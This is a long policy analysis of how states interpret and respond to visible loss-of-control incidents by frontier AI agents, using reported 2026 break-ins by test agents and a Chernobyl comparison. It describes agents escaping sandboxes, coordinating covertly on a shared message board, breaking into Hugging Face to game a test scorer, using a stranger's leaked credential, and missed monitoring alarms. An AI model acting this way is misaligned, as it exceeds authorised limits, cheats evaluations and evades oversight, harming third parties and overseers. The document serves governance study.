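# How states react when a frontier AI system visibly escapes control

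## What counts as a visible loss-of-control incident

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, or a product built on such a model. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. Many now work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, an agent asked for a working program searches the web, writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, sometimes for hours, with nobody checking each step.

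In 2026 four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, confirmed that agents running on their models had entered outside organisations' computers without permission during tests. Because networks cross borders, such an incident can involve governments that had no part in building the system. The *originating state* is the one in whose jurisdiction a company developed the system or was running it when control failed. An *affected state* is one whose systems or territory the AI system entered, or whose people, systems or territory it harmed. How an affected state treats the originating state depends a good deal on what kind of event it thinks has happened, and there are no settled terms for classifying these events yet.

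### Loss of control

Experts and officials widely back two different definitions of loss of control. The International AI Safety Report limits the term to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers any risk from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they could regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, reviews these and many other definitions and finds no consensus. One of the broadest, from a US Senate bill, could include a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

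Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale based on how badly an event hurts people and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation", the lowest level, covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, with economic damage below the threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The known incidents of 2026 all seem to be deviations.

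This report defines a loss-of-control incident as an event in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator authorised, and they fail to prevent it or stop it in time. This threshold is below the top of the scale because no government would survive the most severe outcomes to react to them. If an agent tries to access a system without authorisation and is blocked, it has misbehaved, but its operator has kept control, so the event does not count.

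Misuse by a person can look much like loss of control from outside. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, set up a group of agents and harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents did their own troubleshooting without an operator, but they were still doing what the person who launched them wanted. The maker of the underlying chatbot presumably forbids such use, but a person broke that rule. A state's cyberattack is the same kind of misuse with a government as the user. It is distinguished by intention, which a victim can rarely determine from its own logs.

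The line between loss of control and ordinary malfunction is harder to draw. A system that crashes or gives a wrong answer is performing badly within its limits. But a fault can also push a system past those limits, and Stix and colleagues count such "pure malfunctions" as a possible cause of loss of control, alongside misalignment, where a system pursues something its makers did not want. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system deliberately works against human control, from accidental ones, such as several agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. Both kinds count if the system exceeds its limits and nobody stops it.

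### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its newest models, including one it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers without access to the open internet, and had disabled some of the safeguards that its public products carry. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents in these tests got onto the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

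The agents were only looking for ways to cheat on a test. They were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which made up 198 of the test's 898, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared piece of its infrastructure, and they used it as a message board to divide up the work.

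The best count of the agents involved comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on the reviewers' six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those later joined the attack. The reviewers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's first public statement (2026) said they were seeking the test's solutions. The agents were worried that the scorer might check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

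These figures are estimates. OpenAI chose the dates under review and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's separate report, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The count might be off by some dozens, but it comes from outside OpenAI and is far better than what most victims of an intrusion get.

The damage was real but limited. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's platform, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, some of which they copied to public pages. They also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and found the company's published software clean.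 This matters because tampering there could have spread to everyone who downloads from the site. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI's own chronology leaves little doubt that it failed to stop the agents in time. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call traced it to the security tests and advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out the service they were abusing. OpenAI repaired it, closed the security holes it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes the report as a record of warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

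### What "visible" means

An incident can count as visible when somebody notices it, when somebody traces it to an AI system, or when the public learns of it. At Hugging Face, all of this happened within ten days, but tracing the intruder to its owner took longest.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the break-in from start to finish, and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents ran on, or whose they were. It wrote of an "attacker" who might have used either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had broken or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It did not raise the possibility of an accident at a laboratory, and OpenAI did not suspect one either. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were at risk.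 On 19 July an alarm flagged agents inside OpenAI's network, and the next day its investigators found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. They concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. The public statement followed on 21 July.

For five days, the world knew that AI agents had carried out a break-in and had good reason to suppose that a criminal or a hostile state was behind it. A government that acted in those five days would have relied on that mistaken assumption.

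The other disclosures of 2026 went differently:

- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, revealed that three of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations in tests dating back to April.
- Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported.
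- Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Anthropic found its cases only because the news from OpenAI prompted it to search 141,006 old test runs. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. Some people knew about Google's case well before the public learned of it from the Wall Street Journal. Google says it notified authorities. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the company saw no need for a public announcement because, in its view, its safety checks had worked.

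In this report, a *visible incident* is one that other governments and the public know about and attribute, at least provisionally, to an AI system. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. Each was caught by a victim, found by a company that searched for it or uncovered by a newspaper, and there are probably others.

It can be unclear which states an incident concerns, even when the incident is public. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models entered, and in one of its cases harmful code ran on 15 systems whose owners had no connection with the test. One of those systems may belong to someone in another country. An incident can also have two originating states. Irregular, the firm that ran the tests in which Gemini escaped control, is based in Tel Aviv. If its machines were in Israel, the United States and Israel would both be originating states, because an American company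 developed the system and an Israeli firm lost control of it in Israel.

### Two hard cases

Someone could object that the Hugging Face agents never escaped control. OpenAI had lowered their safeguards on purpose and told them to hack, so on this view it should have expected what they did.

The objection confuses how an agent may act with where it may act. OpenAI authorised attacks on practice targets inside a sandbox. Lowering the safeguards made the models more willing to attack, but it did not make Hugging Face a permitted target, and some of the agents recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. The event therefore meets the definition, but the lowered safeguards limit what one can infer from it, because a public version of the same model, with its protections in place, might well have refused.

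Anthropic's incidents are harder to fit to the first half of the definition. Its instructions told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the models did have access. For most of the time they believed the real companies were part of the exercise, and Anthropic judges the episode closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That describes the cause fairly, but it is also the description that suits Anthropic best, and it fits some runs better than others. One model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking, while a newer one stopped when it realised this. In any case, Anthropic had not authorised attacks on real companies, and it took months to notice them. The model's beliefs matter much less to the company whose database it opened than to an engineer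 trying to prevent the next case.

The other hard case occurred in May, when OpenAI gave an agent in training a task that depended on a file from a protein database. The agent had permission to use the internet but could not find the file, and it then continued the search with a login credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally left exposed. Nobody had asked it to break into anything, and the harm was minimal. The case still meets the definition of a loss-of-control incident as worded, because permission to search the web does not include permission to use a stranger's credential, and nobody stopped the agent.

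A definition broad enough to include such an event will also include many trivial ones, and Stix and colleagues warn that loose usage invites "crying wolf". Requiring that an incident be visible excludes most of these. The search for the protein file stayed inside OpenAI until the August report, and no government had occasion to respond to it. The case is still worrying, because a company can isolate a security test, whereas any customer might give an agent a task with a missing file. If the credential had belonged to a ministry, the ministry would have seen an intruder with a stolen login.

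The first official reactions came from inside the originating state. In an August letter on the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties, arguing that the country "cannot wait for a more consequential incident". Until such duties exist, outsiders depend on what a company chooses to tell them. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that no rule required OpenAI to publish the detail it did. A foreign government has less to go on than an American senator, who can at least write to the company and expect an answer. Suppose the next set of agents turns up in the systems of a hospital or ministry abroad, and for the first five days nobody can say whose they are. What would that government conclude, and what would it do?

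## Four ways a government can read the incident

A government that finds AI agents in the computers of one of its hospitals has to act before it knows much. It will act on some explanation of the event, and the same intrusion can support at least four:

- On the *shared-danger reading*, the same thing could happen in any state with such systems, so all of them need protection from it.
- On the *state-failure reading*, the incident shows what is wrong with the originating state's rules, competence or honesty.
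- On the *developer-failure reading*, the company is at fault, and its government and the technology as such are not.
- On the *hostile-act reading*, the incident was an attack, or the claim of an accident is a cover for one.

A government can hold several of these readings at once, and its ministries may disagree with one another. Outsiders have to infer what officials believe from what the government does. Statements are weaker evidence than actions that require some sacrifice, because almost any government will say after an incident that AI safety is everyone's concern.

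### The conduct to look for

A government that sees the incident as a shared danger has reason to check its own systems. It might offer technical help, disclose its own near misses, copy the safeguard that was missing abroad, or propose rules that bind its own companies. Proposing such rules is the best evidence that it sees the danger as shared, because doing so requires a sacrifice. An offer of help is weaker evidence, because the engineers it sends also learn a good deal about the other country's systems.

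On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published practices for handling "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions by highly capable AI agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. Officials can use this category to record a break-in without assuming there was an attacker. But companies don't have to follow the practices.

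A government that blames the originating state demands an explanation through its diplomats, asks for an inquiry that outsiders can join, and may restrict AI products from that country or impose sanctions. It has little reason to change anything at home if it believes its own rules would have prevented the incident. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, came close to this position in November 2026. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, he said that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, called those models dangerous, and said American leadership in AI was the best defence. Unless he meant only deliberate attacks, the claim is hard to reconcile with the break-ins that four American companies had already confirmed.

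If a government blames the developer, it writes to the company, fines it, sues it or suspends its contracts, while its relations with the developer's home government stay the same. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed in October that AI agents under test had entered live Indian systems. It named no firms, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* reports that the agency urged developers to restrict their agents' internet access, test in simulated environments and report unauthorised activity at once. It also told Indian organisations to strengthen their logins and keep security logs for at least 180 days. It made none of these requests to another government. The advice to Indian organisations suggests that the agency expects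 more such intrusions, whoever was at fault this time, and so also sees the incident partly as a shared danger.

A company's conduct is poor evidence of what a government thinks. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, OpenAI apologised, admitted it had mishandled its response, and promised funding and tighter safeguards, according to The News International's *OpenAI apologizes after rogue AI agent hacks Australian government website* (2026). The apology shows that OpenAI accepted the developer-failure reading, but it would show that the Australian government did too only if the government took no further action.

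A government that reads the incident as a hostile act retaliates by expelling diplomats, indicting officials, disrupting the other side's computers, and perhaps putting forces on alert. An ordinary hacking case followed this pattern in August 2026, when the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers used. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman denied the charge and accused the United States of attacking China's critical infrastructure, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head*, 2026). Neither government was discussing an accident. After a loss-of-control incident, a government that held this reading would also have to dismiss the other side's claim that nobody had ordered the attack.

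Many measures fit more than one reading. A government might ban a foreign model because it distrusts the company, distrusts the company's home government, or wants to protect a domestic competitor. Checking whether the ban also covers domestic models with the same weakness can help distinguish these motives.

The timing of a policy can also mislead. In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Tencent admitted that agents it used to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* points out that Beijing released proposed export controls on advanced AI the day Tencent responded, and that the rules cover agents that can plan and coordinate by themselves. Officials can hardly have drafted the rules that day, and export controls also keep valuable technology from rivals, so the proposal may not be an attempt to restrain Chinese companies after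 a scare.

### Why the same facts support different readings

*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) calls the struggle over what a crisis meant a framing contest. Politicians and their critics both want to escape blame, gain support and defend the policies they already favoured, so they offer competing accounts of what happened and what should follow. Much of the contest is over how grave the event was, whether it was bad luck or a systemic fault, and who is responsible. Each of the four readings combines answers to these questions.

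| Reading | How grave? | Bad luck or systemic fault? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Grave, because it could recur anywhere | A fault in the technology or in how everyone uses it | All who build or run such systems |
| State failure | Grave | A fault in one country's oversight | The originating government |
| Developer failure | Serious but limited | A fault in one company | The company |
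| Hostile act | Grave | Neither, since somebody intended it | The attacker |

A government can also stop at the first question and answer that nothing much happened. This answer is tempting when the incident embarrasses the government, and sometimes it is right. Tencent's agents, for example, were trying to find out, among other things, which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that researchers counted 2,818 attempts to get information from a rival's map service, most of which failed.

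Boin and 't Hart's *From crisis to reform?* (2022) describes two opposite storylines about what causes a crisis. Incumbents tend to blame foreign powers, markets or technologies that nobody could have controlled, while their critics describe the crisis as a symptom of deeper problems in the system. When an incident crosses a border, the affected government has an obvious foreign culprit to blame, but its domestic critics can still ask why a hospital's network was so easy to enter.

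Boin and 't Hart were writing about politics within countries, where rival accounts compete for roughly the same public. Governments mostly address separate publics, and no common inquiry or election decides between their accounts. Publics in different countries could therefore accept incompatible readings of the same AI incident for years.

Governments gave different readings of a case of misuse in October 2026, when attackers sabotaged refrigeration in French supermarkets and spoiled large quantities of food. French authorities treated it as a hostile act, blaming Iran's Revolutionary Guard and warning of consequences. Bessent said that the attackers had used a Chinese model and that Chinese models lack guardrails. China's Ministry of State Security had already presented the sabotage as a general threat to connected equipment and advised stronger passwords. All this comes from Global Times'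 *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, which also quotes a Chinese professor who called Bessent's claim politicised. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but its complaint that Bessent offered no public technical evidence is fair.

The French and American claims could both be true, since Iranian attackers could have used a Chinese model. Each official emphasised the part of the story his government could use.

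New facts can overturn a reading that seemed settled. Boin and 't Hart observe that during the pandemic, politicians had to keep adjusting their accounts as evidence on masks, school closures and the virus itself came in, and that the continuing dispute over these accounts weakened many governments' authority. The same may happen with AI incidents. OpenAI's July statement and the reviewers' August findings gave different motives for the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so a government that had committed to an explanation in July would have had to revise it or defend an outdated one.

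### From a shock to a policy

Even if everyone accepts the same reading of the incident, policy may not change. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when three "streams" meet. The problem stream consists of events and statistics that convince people something is wrong. The solution stream consists of proposals, which specialists have often prepared long before. In the politics stream, the public mood, a new leader or an interest group favours action. A crisis can bring the streams together briefly, but somebody has to have a proposal ready before people lose interest.

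How a government reads the incident affects which proposals look like solutions. If it blames a company, the remedy might be a fine or a licensing requirement. If it sees the incident as an attack, it will want better defences and a way to retaliate.

A government can also accept one response to a problem while resisting another. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security. President Trump and President Xi agreed on an alert system that month. Trump had meanwhile resisted calls to slow AI development, saying that a slowdown would help China catch up. The alert system and the slowdown were both proposed in response to the summer's incidents, but the alert system required much less of either government.

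A government can also respond to a shock with a ready proposal that addresses a different problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the United States' response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. The supplement advocates halting frontier AI, but its example is a good reason not to assume that a large enough shock will produce the right response.

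People who work on AI governance call an event a *warning shot* if it falls short of catastrophe but makes a larger future danger credible to decision-makers. One attempt to say when a warning shot leads to an international agreement compares nuclear accidents, the depletion of the ozone layer and recent pandemics. It arrives at five conditions:

- An institution already exists with the expertise and standing to bring states together.
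- The evidence about what caused the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Political incentives favour cooperation.
- A workable remedy is ready.

The ozone case fits well. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, but governments did not agree on the Montreal Protocol until 1987, two years after scientists announced a hole over Antarctica. By then the UN's environment programme had done the preparatory work, and DuPont, a major manufacturer, had come to support regulation because it had substitutes to sell.

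A second framework, from campaigners for a halt to frontier AI development, has a different aim and eight criteria. The event must be likely and come early enough for a response to matter. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected, because people get used to a danger that grows slowly. People must attribute it to AI, and it must cause a backlash against further AI development. A legitimate policy response must also be available.

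Both frameworks include attribution and a ready response, but "attribution" means something different in each. States need good evidence of what caused the harm to reach an international agreement, whereas a backlash only requires people to believe that AI was to blame. The Hugging Face incident met the standard for a backlash as soon as it became public, but it came close to the standard for an agreement only when OpenAI said whose agents were involved.

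The frameworks also differ on what counts as success. The alert system between Washington and Beijing is an international agreement, so it counts as a success under the five-condition framework. Under the campaigners' framework it is close to a failure, because it does not slow AI development. If a country banned frontier training on its own after an accident, that would be a success under the campaigners' framework but not under the five-condition one.

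Backlash depends on the reading more than any other criterion does. If people think a foreign government attacked them, they will probably be angry at that government and ask for better AI to defend themselves. Bessent's call for American laboratories to stay ahead is an example. A government that reads an incident as a hostile act could take it extremely seriously and still build more powerful systems faster.

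Neither framework has much evidence behind it. The five conditions rest on four main cases, chosen partly because people in AI governance already talk about them. Five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, so four cases cannot show which conditions mattered. "Political alignment" is especially hard to judge in hindsight, since an analyst who knows that states signed a treaty can easily conclude that their incentives were aligned. The campaigners relied on judgement to grade events that were mostly imagined, so nobody has tested their criteria against outcomes.

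Broader research gives some reason for pessimism. Boin and 't Hart report that crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, and cite a 2021 study by Nohrstedt and colleagues that found disasters rarely change disaster policy. That work concerns domestic policy, though, and a treaty is presumably harder to get.

### Does blame prevent cooperation?

It is natural to think that the shared-danger reading leads to cooperation and that blame rules it out. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

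- **P1:** After a visible incident, affected governments blame the originating state.
- **P2:** A government that blames the originating state does not think that it shares the danger.
- **P3:** A government that does not think it shares the danger will not agree to common rules.
- **Conclusion:** After a visible incident, affected governments will not agree to common rules.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but all three have exceptions. India is an exception to P1, since its agency directed its requests to developers and Indian organisations. P1 is more plausible between rival states, but even then a government can decide that a company in the other state acted without that state's knowledge.

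P2 conflates a judgement about the past with one about the future. I can blame my neighbour for carelessly starting a fire and still check my own wiring. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages there. After this was disclosed, China's Ministry of State Security responded in a similar way. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, the ministry criticised the companies involved for failing to disclose details promptly. But most of its warning concerned AI agents in general, which can find a meeting place online and teach one another to get around restrictions.

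Chinese commentary on the Hugging Face incident was also mixed. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* recounts that some commentators saw another case of dangerous American AI, while others asked how Chinese organisations should protect themselves. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, stressed that the technology was American but also described a gap in AI security governance that nobody could ignore any longer.

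P3 is the weakest premise. States make rules with governments they distrust, often because of that distrust. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments blamed Moscow for its secrecy and signed treaties with it within months. Bessent defended the new dialogue with China on similar grounds. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Preventing misunderstanding would justify an alert channel even if only Chinese systems ever failed.

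Some of the other evidence against P3 is weak. On 9 September 2026 China's commerce ministry rejected an American accusation that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of US models on an industrial scale, and said in the same statement that it was willing to hold government talks on AI. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) has the text. In October a foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed a report linking Chinese AI tools to attacks on South Korean financial institutions, including banks, then called for new international rules, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules*. An accused government gives up nothing by calling for rules, and doing so makes it look responsible. The alert channel is better evidence because both governments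 agreed to it.

Governments also won't necessarily cooperate once they see a shared danger. Each may believe that frontier AI threatens everyone and still want the others to slow down first. In September, for example, Trump was willing to exchange warnings with China but not to give up any of the American lead.

Blame can still do damage, because an accused government may withhold the records that investigators need. The commerce ministry's offer of talks came with a threat of countermeasures. The argument is strongest for the hostile-act reading, because a government that thinks it is under attack will hesitate to reveal its weaknesses to the suspected attacker. The argument is much weaker for the state-failure reading.

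### One blackout, four origins

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a regional power grid for a day in winter. Two million people lose their heating, some patients die, and investigators establish within hours that the intruder was an AI agent. The cases below keep the damage the same and vary only where the agent came from. No AI incident of this kind has happened, so the government reactions described are guesses.

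*An ally.* The company that ran the agent calls the grid operator that evening, and its government offers engineers. The affected government would probably blame the company, demand its records and ask for compensation. It has good reason to spare the ally, which it needs for other things. The deaths would make that harder, because opposition politicians would ask why the ally allowed such tests and why their own government had trusted it. After a second blackout from the same country, the affected government would probably hold the ally responsible rather than just the company.

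*A rival.* The call and the offer are the same, but officials now wonder whether the accident is a cover story, since a state that had planned an attack might say exactly the same. The rival could support its account by handing over the agent's complete records, but those would also show what its best systems can do. It would probably hand over only a selection, which would look like concealment. Officials could therefore still suspect a hostile act even if the rival had told the truth throughout. Earlier admissions such as Tencent's might help, by making it at least a little easier to believe that a Chinese company's agents can misbehave without orders.

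*Home.* When a domestic company's system does damage only at home, the government has much less reason to read the incident as a hostile act, though officials would still have to rule out sabotage. The government failed to supervise the company, and it will want the public to blame the developer. Other states have suffered nothing and can take their time. They might copy whatever safeguard the government introduces, or decide that the problem is peculiar to that country. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which did no damage abroad, other governments studied the lessons but made no treaty.

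*Unknown.* If nobody contacts the government to explain the incident, it has no company to sue and no embassy to complain to, and it still has to judge whether another region will lose power tonight. Preparing for an attack is sensible, because mistaking an attack for an accident could be disastrous, while the opposite mistake would do much less harm, provided that the government only disconnects systems, warns its neighbours and looks for the intruder. This does not justify retaliation, which needs a target, and officials under pressure would most likely pick the state they already suspected. The company that ran the agent is in the best position to correct them, because it can compare its own records with the victim's, as OpenAI eventually did. But it would first have to notice its agent's role, and then admit to having caused a blackout in which people died.

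## Chernobyl: blame and cooperation together

In April 1986 the Swedish government faced something like the last of these cases. Radiation was rising on its territory, and no other government had called to explain it. A reactor had exploded in the early hours of 26 April at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, about 60 miles north of Kiev. Over the next five months, Western governments accused Moscow of secrecy, and Moscow accused them of lying. On 26 September the Soviet Union, the United States and many other states signed two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

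### Two days of silence

The Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, discussed the accident on 28 April. The working record, translated by the National Security Archive, an American institute, as *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), contains no argument for staying silent. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, wanted to issue a statement quickly, and several others agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway.

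But the Soviet leaders were thinking mainly of their own public. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told the meeting that the cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. There is no record of anyone proposing to warn the countries further along its path. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, came closest when he suggested giving friendly states special information because they bought Soviet reactor equipment. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first.

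On the same day, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected abnormally high radiation and first suspected a leak at their own plant. The Swedish embassy in Moscow then asked the Soviet atomic power agency whether one of its reactors was leaking, and an official replied, "We have no information to provide", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Swedish experts traced the radiation to the Kiev area and asked again, without success. Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna to which both Cold War blocs belonged, was also pressing the Soviet delegate there for information.

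The Soviet government then issued a 42-word statement. MonitoRadio (1986), an American news programme, reported the next day that Radio Moscow had announced that a commission was investigating an accident and that help was on its way to the victims. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the statement came only after repeated inquiries from abroad. The Politburo record suggests instead that the leaders were already deciding to make one, but it is a set of excerpts and does not explain why they had told other governments nothing in the previous two days. Foreign pressure probably at least hastened the statement.

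Dobrynin gave the Americans too much credit. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) summarises a heavily redacted memo showing that the CIA learned of the accident on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. So despite its spy satellites, the United States depended on a small neutral country that happened to be downwind. The fallout also contained evidence of its origin, which helped Swedish experts work out most of what had happened within two days of the accident. Hugging Face, by contrast, needed OpenAI's records to learn whose agents had broken in.

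The Politburo met again on 29 April and heard a much worse report, little of which reached the outside world. Vorotnikov (1986), a Politburo member, wrote in his diary that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor practically destroyed (*April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*).

### Blame in Tokyo

The leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, were due to meet in Tokyo from 4 May. In *Radio Address to the Nation on the President's Trip*, Reagan (1986) contrasted the openness of these democracies with Soviet "secrecy and stubborn refusal" to tell other countries about what he called a common danger. He said the Soviets owed the world an explanation, and he repeated an American offer of help.

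Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, claimed that international law already obliged a state to inform others promptly when an accident crossed its borders. He may have been right about customary law, but no general treaty imposed such a duty. The administration also took care not to cast suspicion on American reactors. Time's *Deadly Meltdown* quotes the White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, calling American plants "quite different from the Soviet system", and reports another aide's worry that hysteria might spread to the American power industry. This is close to a pure state-failure reading, in which the accident reflected on Soviet honesty and engineering but not on nuclear power in general.

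Secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. After hiding the accident for two days, the Soviet government said that two people had died on the day of the explosion. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) describes an American memo which reported that the entire intelligence community found this figure "preposterous". The analysts had assumed that about a hundred people were close to the reactor, but the night shift was small and the figure was correct.

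The Los Angeles Times' *3 Nations Vow to Raise Nuclear Issue in Tokyo* (1986) reported that Japan, West Germany and Italy wanted nuclear safety to be a major topic at the summit, while Shultz hoped the summit would deal with terrorism and did not want nuclear safety to dominate it. At a press conference, West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl chided Moscow for its delay and said that the summit should prepare for international cooperation in similar accidents and settle whether states must report them (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

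The G7 issued its statement on 5 May. The text, in the American Presidency Project's *Tokyo Economic Summit Conference Statement on the Soviet Nuclear Reactor Accident* (1986), is only four paragraphs long:

- The leaders expressed sympathy and offered medical and technical help.
- They declared each state responsible for the safety of its plants and for prompt, complete information about accidents, said that their own countries met "exacting standards", and named the Soviet Union as having failed to inform others.
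- They noted with satisfaction that Moscow was about to hold talks with Blix.
- They asked for an international convention on reporting nuclear accidents, with the least possible delay.

Nine days after the explosion, an accusation against the Soviet Union and a proposal for a treaty with it appeared two paragraphs apart in the same document. Almost nobody outside the country yet knew why the reactor had blown up.

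Declassified Japanese diplomatic records, reported by The Japan Times (2017), help explain the wording of the G7 statement. On 29 April the foreign ministry warned its European embassies that the accident could gravely affect Japan's own nuclear policy, and asked them to gather information. On 1 May the government drew up a secret plan to reaffirm that nuclear power was necessary and to set up an international system for sharing information about accidents. References to "radiation" and "concerns" then disappeared from the draft statement. The published text contains neither word and predicts that properly managed nuclear power will be used more and more widely.

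Blaming Moscow for its silence could serve both aims. If the scandal was that the Soviets had told nobody, the remedy was a duty to report accidents, and Japan's reactors could keep running. A foreign ministry official at the summit later admitted that nobody in the government or the industry had thought Japanese plants might be dangerous too. The Japan Times connects this missed chance to debate stronger safety rules with the complacency that the Fukushima accident exposed in 2011, though the link is indirect because many other decisions lay between the two accidents.

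The governments in Tokyo therefore accepted only half of the shared-danger reading. They agreed that fallout from any country could reach any other, but not that every country's reactors could explode. This was enough for a treaty on notification, but would have been a poor basis for one on reactor safety.

### Gorbachev's answer

Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May, on Soviet television. *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)* (1986), the Russian text of the speech, begins with the casualties and the rescue work. Gorbachev then accused politicians and media in some NATO countries, above all the United States, of an unbridled anti-Soviet campaign, with false reports of thousands of dead and a deserted Kiev. He claimed that the G7 leaders had used Chernobyl to distract the world from the arms race. He considered the complaint about missing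 information contrived, saying that the Americans had taken ten days to inform their own Congress about Three Mile Island and months to inform the rest of the world. That comparison is hard to take seriously, because the press covered the American accident heavily at the time.

Without much of a transition, he then made four proposals:

1. States with nuclear power should create an international regime for developing it safely, with prompt notification of accidents and arrangements for mutual help.
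2. They should hold a special conference in Vienna under the IAEA to discuss this.
3. The IAEA should get a larger role and more resources.
4. The United Nations and its agencies for health and the environment should take a bigger part in nuclear safety.

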